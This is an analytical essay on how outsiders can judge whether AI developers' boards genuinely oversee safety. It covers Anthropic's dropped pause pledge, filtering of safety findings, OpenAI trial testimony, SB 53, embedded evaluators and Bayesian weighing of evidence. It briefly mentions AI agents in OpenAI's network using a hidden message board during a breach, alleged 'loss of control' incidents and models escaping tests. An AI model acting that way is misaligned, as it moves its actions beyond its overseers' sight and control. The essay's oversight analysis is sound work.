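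### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

A delay is easier to judge if the company had already promised to delay under certain conditions. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for catastrophic risks, committed it to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

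Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping development would not help anyone, and that promises by one company made little sense while its competitors raced ahead. If only the most careful developer stops, less careful ones set the pace. The careful developer also loses the advanced models it needs for its safety research, and much of its influence over governments and the rest of the industry.

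Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told Time he was worried that, without a clear tripwire, danger might now grow gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm. The newsletter Transformer titled its account *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Writing later in the same newsletter about the GPT-6.1 Astra case, Jackson gave OpenAI credit for its decision but thought it negligent to leave such decisions to any private company, because each has a financial reason to release the best model and its competitors may take advantage of a delay.

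Kaplan's argument is serious, but it is stronger for some dangers than for others. A pause at Anthropic prevents its model from being stolen or escaping from a test, whatever its competitors do. But if some company will soon build a model that can design a pathogen, a pause by one company may delay that by only a few weeks. A board considering the change could have kept the old commitment for dangers like theft and escape and relaxed it for dangers like the pathogen model.

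The new policy also calls for a pause less often. Suppose Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate for one new model in ten, and it has a significant lead 30% of the time. If the two are unrelated, both conditions hold for only 3% of new models. Anthropic also judges its own lead, and companies can get different answers depending on whether they measure a lead by test scores, months or revenue.

One can defend the change as more honest. If directors would have abandoned the old promise as soon as it became hard to keep, outsiders were relying on a commitment that didn't exist and are better off knowing. Anthropic also restricted Mythos Preview and paused some of its training after dropping the promise, so it is clearly still willing to hold things back.

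We can judge the board partly by how it handled the decision to drop the promise. The policy then in force required the board to approve changes, so the directors should have had a chance to object. We would want to know whether they asked for evidence that competitors would carry on during a pause, whether they considered keeping part of the commitment, and whether they decided how to measure a significant lead before anyone needed to claim one.

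## Safety staff's direct access to directors

Directors can hardly question a proposal from managers if they don't know what the managers may have left out, and asking the same managers again is a poor check. Directors have a better one if the people who test models and investigate incidents can reach them without an executive's permission.

### What gets lost on the way up

Directors may not hear about a safety problem even if nobody lies. Suppose an engineer finds a serious fault, and her team leader, the head of safety, the chief executive and whoever writes the board papers each decide in turn whether to pass it on. If each of them passes on 80% of such findings, the directors hear about 41% of them (0.8^4). The estimated risk can also fall along the way. If the engineer estimates a 20% chance of harm, and three people in turn cut the figure they receive by a quarter because they think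 she is being overcautious, the directors read about 8%.

Executives also have their own reasons to doubt bad news. A chief executive who wants to launch in March will look harder for flaws in a test that would delay the launch than in one that wouldn't. Directors then learn little when executives report no danger. Suppose one release in ten carries a serious danger. If executives would report 90% of these dangers, the absence of a report should lower a director's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to about 1%. If they would report only 30%, her estimate should fall only to about 7%. She can't find out which rate applies by asking the executives.

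Safety staff can give the director a second source of information. If they would tell her about half of the dangers that the executives leave out, silence from both groups should lower her probability of a danger from 7% to just under 4%. But the staff have to decide for themselves what to tell her. If the chief executive sets their bonuses and reads their slides first, they may keep quiet about exactly the dangers he would have left out, in which case their silence should leave her probability at 7%.

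Directors still can't listen to everyone. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in May 2026 that about 200 people at the company work on safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. If each of them took one concern a year to the committee, its part-time members would receive about four a week. Staff can also be mistaken, or exaggerate a danger to win an argument with another team. Someone therefore has to sort the concerns. An assistant who works for the directors has less reason to withhold an awkward one than an assistant who works for the chief executive.

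### A right of access and its use

A company can give every engineer the right to write to a director by adding one sentence to a policy, so the right alone is weak evidence of genuine oversight. If 90% of genuine boards and 80% of ceremonial ones have such a policy, its likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. Use of the right is much stronger evidence. For example, a tester might have put an item on the committee's agenda last year, and the directors might have ordered more tests because of it. If that happens in a given year at 50% of companies with genuine boards and 5% of those with ceremonial boards, the ratio is 10.

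Safety staff are more likely to use their access to directors if they can meet them privately. The New York Stock Exchange requires a listed company's audit committee to meet periodically with its auditors without management, and a safety committee could do the same with the head of testing. The committee should schedule these meetings well in advance, such as every quarter, so that an engineer can raise a complaint without first revealing that she has one by requesting a special meeting.

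Whoever writes the agenda influences what directors hear. If managers write it, safety staff who attend can only answer questions on subjects the managers chose. An evaluator can check earlier drafts of the agenda to see whether safety staff ever added an item and whether an executive removed it.

OpenAI's committee gave some experts better access to directors at first, when the heads of preparedness and security were members. The committee became more independent when they left it, but which experts directors hear from now depends on who is invited.

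Directors also have to act on what they hear. The best-documented example at OpenAI comes from the weeks before the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had discussed his concerns about Altman with the three independent directors. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Adam D'Angelo, or perhaps all three together, asked him to collect supporting screenshots, and the resulting memo ran to 52 pages.

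Asking for screenshots is a good follow-up because it replaces one person's impression with something others can check. But Sutskever was a director and could reach the others without help, so the example tells us little about whether a junior tester could have done the same. Directors who listen only to staff still get a filtered account, so at some point they also need to show the executive the evidence and hear his answer.

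### Whether staff dare to use it

Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, said he had discussed a proposal with a board member and a senior executive. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that he and others wrote the proposal in August. It called for AI companies to agree not to build models whose written reasoning people can't read. So at least one researcher could reach a director about a serious technical danger, although we don't know what the director did next.

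It isn't clear whether these discussions had anything to do with his dismissal. OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher, which all of them deny. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company's research leaders as writing that the investigation found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three published, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers told the Journal that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also mention a rumour about a shared "board-level memo", which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

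The dismissals could weaken the directors' access to information even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Tomek Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid of raising safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and he was passing on what others had told him. But if he is right, the effect could be large. If three employees notice the same danger and each independently has a 60% chance of telling a director, the chance that at least one does so is about 94%. If fear halves each person's chance to 30%, the overall chance falls to about 66%.

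The letter, sent to the Safety and Security Committee among others, also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The committee could have responded by reading the security team's evidence, interviewing the three and telling staff in writing what they may discuss with directors. Any of these steps would be good evidence of genuine oversight, because directors who only wanted to appear accessible to staff would have little reason to question a dismissal that managers had already defended in public.

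### What OpenAI's former directors said under oath

The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI in April and May 2026 produced the most detailed evidence so far of what an AI developer's directors were told. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026), former director Helen Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media rather than from the company's leaders.

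Toner had seen screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Toner wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being very well informed. Toner had come to believe that Altman was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

Tasha McCauley's doubts about what Altman told the directors were serious because, according to Piedmont Exedra's account of her testimony, OpenAI's nonprofit structure could work only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. She also said Altman's behaviour had led to "repeated crisis events".

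Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that GPT-4 went into use in India before the company's Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. That board was an internal panel that examined models before release, separate from the board of directors. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), nobody mentioned the missed review during a six-hour directors' meeting, and the directors found out when an employee told one of them in the hallway afterwards.

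If Hagey's account is right, the directors learned from a chance conversation with an employee what they hadn't been told in the official meeting. Such access is fragile, because they might have heard nothing if the employee had left early. A rule requiring the panel to tell a director within two days of any missed review would have removed the reliance on chance.

The ChatGPT launch is weaker evidence of concealment than it first seems, because OpenAI released it in November 2022 as a research preview and managers may not have expected it to be important enough to tell the directors. Even if so, the company had no working rule for when managers should notify the board about a new product. The directors share some responsibility for this, since Toner already expected to be left uninformed and a year passed between the launch and Altman's dismissal. An evaluator would want to know which reporting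 rules the directors asked for in that year and how Altman replied.

### How much the testimony should count

Musk's lawyers chose this evidence to help a competitor of OpenAI win a lawsuit, and they had no reason to look for occasions when Altman kept the board well informed. Toner and McCauley had their own decision to defend. They also served together and presumably discussed these events many times, so their accounts are closer to one piece of evidence than two. A specific claim, such as having learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, deserves more weight than a general impression of secrecy recalled years later, because the directors' emails from that week could confirm or refute it.

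Altman denied that he had tried to deceive the board, but accepted that trust between them had broken down. KTVU quotes him as saying that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" and never intended them. His denial concerned his motives, and directors can be left uninformed even when no one means to deceive them.

Testifying for OpenAI, Kolter said, "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety." He joined the board in August 2024, so he could not speak from experience about what directors heard in 2022. His testimony is more useful as evidence about the present committee, but he was defending oversight he is responsible for, and a director may not know when managers are keeping information from him.

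The verdict doesn't show whether Toner and McCauley were right about what the board knew, because the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late. The advisory jury reached that decision on 18 May 2026 in less than two hours. The judge adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims, and Musk said he would appeal. The trial damaged both sides' claims to be careful guardians of AI. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, neither side offered "a clean, reassuring story about AI governance".

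Most of the directors have also changed since then. D'Angelo remains, but Toner, McCauley and Sutskever have left. Campbell testified that she worried the directors who arrived after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. OpenAI has partly answered that concern by appointing Kolter and Paul Christiano, both AI researchers. Altman, however, is still chief executive. The testimony is therefore better evidence of how he informed his board in 2022 and 2023 than of whether today's directors accept being left uninformed.

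An investigation before Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 could have examined the same problem while memories were fresh. It concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. But Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. If so, any employee who knew that the directors had been misled would have had to give her name when reporting on a chief executive who had already returned.

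### Reporting channels that the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to let employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents report anonymously inside the company. These employees can report violations of SB 53. They can also report if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

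The company must send a monthly update to the person who made the report. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. This duty doesn't cover an officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. The rule removes some of the filtering by managers, who can't lawfully keep a report from the board because they consider it unimportant.

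A quarter is a long time at an AI developer, though. If OpenAI had briefed its directors in mid-June 2026, it could have waited until September, two months after the Hugging Face breach, to show them a report that an employee filed on 27 June about the agents in its network. The law's requirements are also hard to meet. An engineer who thinks monitoring is too thin may not believe that it already poses a specific and substantial danger, and one who maintains internal software may not count as a covered employee.

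SB 53 also forbids retaliation. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. It doesn't cover reports to outside safety researchers such as METR.

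Outsiders will learn very little about a particular board from these rules. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed, combined across companies. Reports made inside a company stay there. The channel's existence isn't a useful sign either, since all large developers must have one. A company could publish the number of reports, how quickly each reached a director and how many led the directors to request a change. Even then, a year without reports might mean that staff saw no danger or that they didn't trust the channel.

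The European Union takes a broader approach in its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to define who is responsible for managing severe risks at each level of the company, including a supervisory board or another independent body. They must also give those responsible enough resources, including access to information.

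In the same part of the code, signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The code gives examples of what this might look like:

- staff can challenge decisions about risk
- anonymous surveys find that they feel comfortable raising concerns
- they use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report
- the company does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about these risks

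A survey is more informative than a reporting policy because it can reveal fear that keeps people from using the policy. If the share of testers who said they would take a concern to a director fell from 90% in 2025 to 55% after the dismissals of October 2026, the directors would know that their information had probably become worse. But the items in the code are only examples, so a company can keep its commitment without running a survey. Signatories send their full safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary. The AI Office might therefore learn whether staff can reach the directors, but other outsiders probably won't.

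### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

A company can also change what directors hear by reorganising its safety staff. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), relying on the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. The team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams reportedly took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining before a stock-market listing.

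OpenAI told Constantin that it had not disbanded the Preparedness team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. In both accounts, specialists in different risks now lead the work. The main difference is whether this arrangement still counts as a Preparedness team.

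Who briefs the directors matters more to them than the name. If the cyber and biology leads can each speak to the committee, it may hear more detail than it did from one team leader. If only Jain can, she has to condense everyone's work, and directors will find it hard to tell what she left out. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks together. A model might be just below the danger thresholds for both cyberattacks and self-improvement. Each specialist could then reasonably report no problem, even though the combination might deserve a director's attention.

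A benign reading is also plausible. A biologist who works beside the people training a model may spot a problem earlier than one in a separate team, and may get it fixed more easily. In September Jain publicly explained why OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so the head of safety evidently still took part in major release decisions.

The reorganisation came after several others. The Next Web lists the Superalignment team, which OpenAI dissolved in May 2024, the AGI Readiness team, which followed that October, and the Mission Alignment team, which lasted 16 months until February 2026. Each change can break a working relationship, because a director who knew whom to call about a strange test result has to find someone new. But these changes don't show that staff lost access to the board, since nobody has published how much access any of these teams had. The committee's calendar would help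 show whether access changed. If the head of Preparedness met the directors five times in the first half of 2026 and none of the specialists met them in the second half, access got worse, but if the specialists met them ten times, it probably improved.

### Comparing what directors and staff knew on the same date

The most direct way to find out whether information reaches a board is to pick a date and compare what staff knew with what directors knew. The date should usually be the day of an important decision. An evaluator would reconstruct the staff's knowledge from test results, incident logs and messages, and the directors' knowledge from board papers, emails and minutes. Here is an invented example for a model that a company released on 9 March:

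| Fact | When staff knew | When directors knew |
|---|---|---|
| The model completed most of a simulated attack | 2 March | 8 March, but only as "below threshold" |
| Engineers had stopped testing after two days | 2 March | Never |
| Two testers advised waiting | 5 March | 20 March |
| Monitoring was switched off during some tests | 6 March | 8 March |

On the day of the release, the directors properly understood only the last of these four facts. Directors don't need to know everything that staff know, so the evaluator should ask whether the other three facts could have changed the decision.

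She should also find out where each fact stopped. Leaving aside facts that staff take straight to a director,

share reaching directors = share reaching executives × share executives pass on

Suppose staff knew ten important facts, executives heard eight of them and directors heard four. Staff passed on 80% of what they knew and executives passed on 50% of what they heard, so directors heard 40%. Executives held back more than staff did, so direct access would help by letting directors hear from staff without going through executives. If executives had heard only four facts and passed on all of them, direct access would help less, because staff who don't think a finding is worth mentioning to their managers are unlikely to take it to a director.

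The Hugging Face breach shows why direct access to directors matters. The leaders of OpenAI's response in early July didn't know about the agents' message board, so if the directors didn't know about it either, the executives may not have withheld anything. But two employees reportedly warned top executives about poor monitoring. If their account is right, the board papers from the following weeks would show whether the warning reached the directors.

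A small gap between what safety staff know and what directors know is a good sign, but well-informed directors can still approve whatever managers propose. Suppose the gap is small at 80% of companies with genuine boards and 40% of those with ceremonial boards. A small gap then doubles the odds that a board is genuine, raising an observer's estimate from 50% to 67%. A large gap divides the odds by three, lowering the estimate from 50% to 25%. Directors might still have an excuse for a large gap if managers broke a clear reporting rule that the board had set and tried to enforce.

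Managers could make the gap look smaller by sending directors a 600-page file the night before a meeting. An evaluator should therefore interview the directors before showing them the record, and count a fact as known only if they can explain it or asked about it at the time. To limit hindsight bias, someone who doesn't know how the release turned out should choose the facts to compare.

Some of what staff knew will have left no record because they discussed it in person or in self-deleting messages. Interviews can fill part of this gap, but an evaluator may not be free to publish what she hears. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms from the agreement with one assessor, Apollo Research. Under these terms, Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or there is independent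 proof. If a tester told Apollo that she had known of a danger three weeks before the directors did, Apollo would need her dated test report and the board papers to publish that without OpenAI's confirmation.

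## Independent checks on what a board does

Most of the evidence considered so far is what a company happened to record or chose to publish. An outsider can also produce new evidence, without waiting for a catastrophe, if the company or the law gives her enough access. She can trace incidents she chooses, present the directors with a realistic warning, compare what they wrote before a release with what they did, or watch them at work.

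### Tracing incidents drawn at random

The evaluator starts with a list of everything that staff or monitoring tools flagged over the past year and picks cases from it at random. For each case, she finds the earliest record and traces the case upwards from there, noting who saw it, what they thought it was, whom they told and when. If the case reached the directors, she notes what they asked and what changed. If it didn't, she checks whether the reporting rule in force at the time allowed that.

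The evaluator has to draw the cases at random because a company that picks them can pick ones it handled well. Suppose two companies each had 100 serious incidents last year, and the careful one mishandled five while the careless one mishandled 40. Either could hand over ten well-handled cases, so a clean set chosen by the company has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the evaluator draws ten at random, the chance of a clean set is about 58% for the careful company and about 0.4% for the careless one, which gives a likelihood ratio of more than 100.

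Cases that a company's critics choose have the opposite bias. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Because the plaintiff compiled the list, a random sample from it would overstate how often OpenAI handles incidents badly, even if all 80 happened as alleged.

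A simple random draw of staff alerts can easily miss the few that directors should hear about. If six of 300 alerts deserved a director's attention, a draw of 15 would contain 0.3 of them on average. The evaluator should therefore read every case that managers rated severe, plus a random sample of those rated minor to check that the ratings were correct. OpenAI's on-call staff may well have created a case that would be rated minor when they decided in June 2026 that the ExploitGym run could continue.

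The method fails if the list is incomplete. One check is to draw some cases from raw material such as server crashes and monitoring logs. Another is to have the security team plant ten harmless test incidents. If only seven appear on the list, it probably misses many real ones too.

Tracing also takes time, and using AI agents to speed it up works poorly. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, wrote afterwards that the output of the agents they used was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Having a person read 15 cases in full may be more useful than having a model summarize 1,500.

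### Exercises in which directors must decide

An exercise comes closest to testing genuine oversight as defined at the start, because the evaluator can change the evidence and see whether the decision changes. She writes a board paper about an invented model, with test results, a launch date and a recommendation from managers to go ahead. Engineers who don't report to those managers check that the paper is realistic. In one version the model breaks into a simulated hospital network in 30 of 50 attempts, and in another it breaks in once. The directors see several cases over a year, some alarming and some not, and must decide each one in the time they would have for a real decision.

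The evaluator needs the mild cases to identify directors who have decided to stop everything to look strict. She can also see whether the directors know they have the power to halt a release, whether enough of them can meet on a Saturday, and whether anyone asks to speak to the engineer who ran the tests.

The main weakness of an exercise is that directors lose nothing by stopping an imaginary release. Suppose a genuine board stops 70% of releases after a strong warning. It will stop at least three out of four in an exercise about 65% of the time. A ceremonial board that stops only 10% would do so 0.4% of the time if it behaved as usual, so a genuine board is about 176 times as likely to produce this result. But if ceremonial directors stop 60% of imaginary releases because they know someone is testing them, they will stop at least three out of four 48% of the time, and a genuine board is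 only 1.4 times as likely to do so.

A surprise exercise would be a better test, but directors who believe a false warning might call a regulator or, at a listed company, alert investors. A compromise is to tell directors that one or two board papers a year will be tests, without saying which, and to have the chair reveal each test before any instructions go out. Even then, an exercise shows much more about a board's competence than about its willingness to give up money. Poor handling is still worrying, because the board failed even though the right decision would have cost the company nothing.

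### Forecasts and stopping conditions set in advance

Real releases put money at stake, so the evaluator needs a statement, written before anyone has seen the results, of what the directors expect and what would make them stop. Campos and colleagues recommend pairing these conditions. A "key risk indicator" measures how dangerous the model is, and a "key control indicator" measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own. For example, if a model completes a simulated attack on a power company in more than one attempt in five, its developer will not release it until the safeguards block 99% of outside testers' attempts at misuse. They point out that companies can do nearly all of this work before the final training run, leaving only the measuring for the busy weeks before a launch.

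The evaluator later compares the measured results with the thresholds and with what the company did. If the model crossed a threshold and the company held it back, the directors kept a promise that a ceremonial board would have found much harder to keep than a genuine one. If the company released the model anyway, she asks who agreed to that. Usually the model will not have crossed a threshold, and she then learns little about whether the directors would have kept their promise.

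The forecasts help in those cases. Suppose the directors expected the model to succeed in 5% of attempts and it succeeded in 18%. That is still below the 20% threshold, so the company broke no rule. But attentive directors would want to know why the forecast was so far off and what the next model might do. If the minutes don't show them asking, the forecast probably never reflected their own judgment.

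Companies can defeat this method by setting a threshold no model will reach, so the evaluator should work out how many past models would have crossed it. Engineers can stop testing early to keep a score down, in which case someone has to repeat the test. A company can also change the condition before it applies.

Anthropic's 2023 policy divided models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each one, and promised to define level 4 by the time the company reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections without having defined level 4 as promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for level 4. Obsolete replied that the original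 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which were still missing. The company had disclosed the change in a marked-up document linked from its website, but few readers would have found it.

Companies should be able to correct a bad threshold, and the 2023 policy was a first attempt. The evaluator should use the version of the policy in force when the directors made their forecast, and check when they approved any change and what they knew at the time. A revision adopted six months before the test results is much less suspicious than one adopted the week after.

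### Watching directors at work

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, has the longest experience of examining how boards behave. It began supervising behaviour and culture in 2010, after the financial crisis convinced it that figures alone were not enough (De Nederlandsche Bank's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*). VoxEU's *Supervising culture and behaviour at financial institutions* describes the bank as the first supervisor to treat behaviour and culture as distinct risks. The bank wanted to press boards to change before losses appeared, which is also what an outsider wants at an AI developer.

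Between May 2011 and December 2012 De Nederlandsche Bank carried out about 30 examinations of banks, insurers and pension funds. They concentrated on the boards, and on how they led, made decisions and communicated. In a 2015 presentation about the bank's method, Wieke Scholten (2015) listed the steps:

1. an intake meeting and a study of the company's documents
2. a survey, and written self-assessments
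3. interviews
4. observation of a meeting
5. a report, followed by later checks on whether anything changed

It helps that supervisors observe the board late in this sequence, because by then they know from the papers and interviews which subjects ought to come up. If four interviewees at an AI developer had worried about the monitoring of internal models, and the directors spent 50 minutes on a product launch and three on monitoring, the supervisors would notice, whereas someone who had only watched the meeting might think it went well.

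*De Nederlandsche Bank*, a case study by the UK's Financial Reporting Council, describes one worrying pattern, a tendency towards "consensus and optimism", in which boards don't discuss risks in enough detail and directors come to feel dissent is unwelcome. Minutes would hardly show this, because directors who feel unable to object say nothing. Steven Maijoor, who chairs supervision at De Nederlandsche Bank, is wary of dwelling on culture as such. "Ultimately, this is about behaviors," he said in Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*. An observer can count how often a director questions the chief executive but can only guess at a company's values, so his focus on behavior also suits AI developers.

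European supervisors began adopting the method in 2014. Allen & Overy's *Culture matters* explains that the European Central Bank occasionally sits in on board and committee meetings to see whether the chief executive or chair dominates and which subjects directors neglect. The bank does not want to attend regularly or take over management's job. In one review of board effectiveness, it found that a "culture of constructive challenge" was often missing, so its supervisors don't simply approve what they see.

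It is hard to say whether supervisors' reviews of boards have made banks safer. De Nederlandsche Bank's *From reflex to reflection* concluded that much had improved in over a decade, although directors still needed to spend more time on reflection. But the supervisor was assessing its own programme, and no one knows how the same boards would have changed without it. Banks also have to cooperate with their supervisor, and no supervisor has comparable powers over the boards of AI developers.

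### What AI developers have promised so far

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators could follow the decisions about how the company builds and deploys models, and "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments". If those decisions include the directors', evaluators could also check what the board does.

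Independent checking has started below board level. On 15 October six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question. They have no access to customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. The exclusion of privileged information could matter a great deal for judging directors, because lawyers prepare or comment on much of what a board reads. Reuters mentions no access to board papers or meetings, which an ordinary risk assessor wouldn't have either.

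Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its approach to bank supervision, in which regulators post resident examiners inside the largest banks. But METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

An earlier METR project, separate from the embedding, shows what such access can produce. On 5 November METR published an analysis based on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had a year before. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that "we redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Directors ought to want the finding about the pace of improvement,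 and an evaluator of the board would next ask when they received it and whether they changed any plan because of it.

OpenAI's four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, examine models, training and safeguards. Mowshowitz points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. METR had asked to study internal incidents, but its first assessment covers one large training run. A second project, which OpenAI and Transluce plan for early 2027, comes closest to examining the directors' work because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

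The assessors also have much less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report, adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

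Signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection work. They also agreed to name an independent board committee to "oversee and receive reports from" the internal teams and the auditors, and to ensure that the company fixes any problems (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)). If companies follow the accord, auditors will have a route to the board that managers don't control. But nobody has the job of checking what the committee does with the reports. The accord is also voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets neither a common auditor nor a single method of testing.

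Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A legal duty is harder to abandon than a pledge, but like other audits, these will be weak evidence if they check only procedures. They will be more useful for judging a board if auditors must trace what happened to the previous year's findings after the directors received them.

### Acting for the observer, silence and pay

Directors may behave better when they know someone is watching. Suppose that 80% of genuine boards seriously challenge managers in a given meeting, compared with 20% of ceremonial ones. If an observer's presence raises the second figure to 50%, the likelihood ratio for a serious challenge falls from 4 to 1.6. An observer can reduce this problem by attending one meeting in four without notice and comparing its minutes with those of the other three. She can also rely more on events from before she arrived, which is another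 reason to begin with documents. If directors ask better questions all year because an observer might turn up, the public is safer, even though the observer learns less about the board.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. If directors expect their doubts to appear in a newspaper, they may voice them by telephone instead, and the formal meeting will no longer show their real deliberations. Bank supervisors deal with this by keeping their observations of individual banks private and publishing patterns across many banks. An evaluator of AI boards could publish her conclusion, what she could not see, and how many of her recommendations the board adopted, without attributing remarks to anyone.

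Staff need protection as well. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's dismissals, Mikita Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this. One measure under discussion in October was having company employees observe the embedded teams at work (Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). This might stop leaks of trade secrets, but engineers will not say much about their chief executive in front of a colleague who is observing. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews.

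Auditors may also be lenient with the companies that hire them. Suppose 10% of genuine boards and 60% of ceremonial ones have a serious fault that an auditor would find. If she reports 90% of such faults, a clean report is about twice as likely for a genuine board as for a ceremonial one. If she reports only 30% for fear of losing the client, it is only about 1.2 times as likely, and the report is nearly worthless as evidence.

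Anthropic's two main evaluators, Accenture and METR, have different financial ties to it. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued against such ties in an open letter. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models (NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). METR therefore has less to lose from a harsh report than Accenture does, but it could still lose its access, and Anthropic still chose it. A body that AI companies fund jointly but don't control could appoint evaluators for fixed terms, so that no company could replace an evaluator it disliked.

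### Combining signs that share a source

Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a board is genuine and finds three signs in its favour, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If they are independent, she multiplies them:

3 × 3 × 3 = 27, or a probability of about 96%

Now suppose the signs are an annual report describing how the safety committee questioned a release, an executive's interview about the same episode, and an auditor's summary based on that interview. All three rest on one statement by the company and would be false if it were false, so the observer should count them as one sign. The odds are then 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

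Many cases fall in between. In general, she should ask how probable each new sign is under each kind of board, given the signs she already has. Perhaps, after the annual report, 90% of genuine boards and 60% of ceremonial ones would produce a supporting interview, a ratio of 1.5. After the report and the interview, 95% and 80% might produce a supporting summary, a ratio of about 1.2. Multiplying these by the ratio for the annual report gives odds of about 5.3 to 1 that the board is genuine, or 84%.

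METR's review of a 2025 risk report by Anthropic is an example of partial dependence. Anthropic supplied all the nonpublic evidence, which consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees (METR). These sources still count as more than one piece of evidence, because staff wrote the documents before METR asked its questions and could not have tailored them to the answers. METR also used its own earlier measurements of Anthropic's models, which did not depend on what the company told it.

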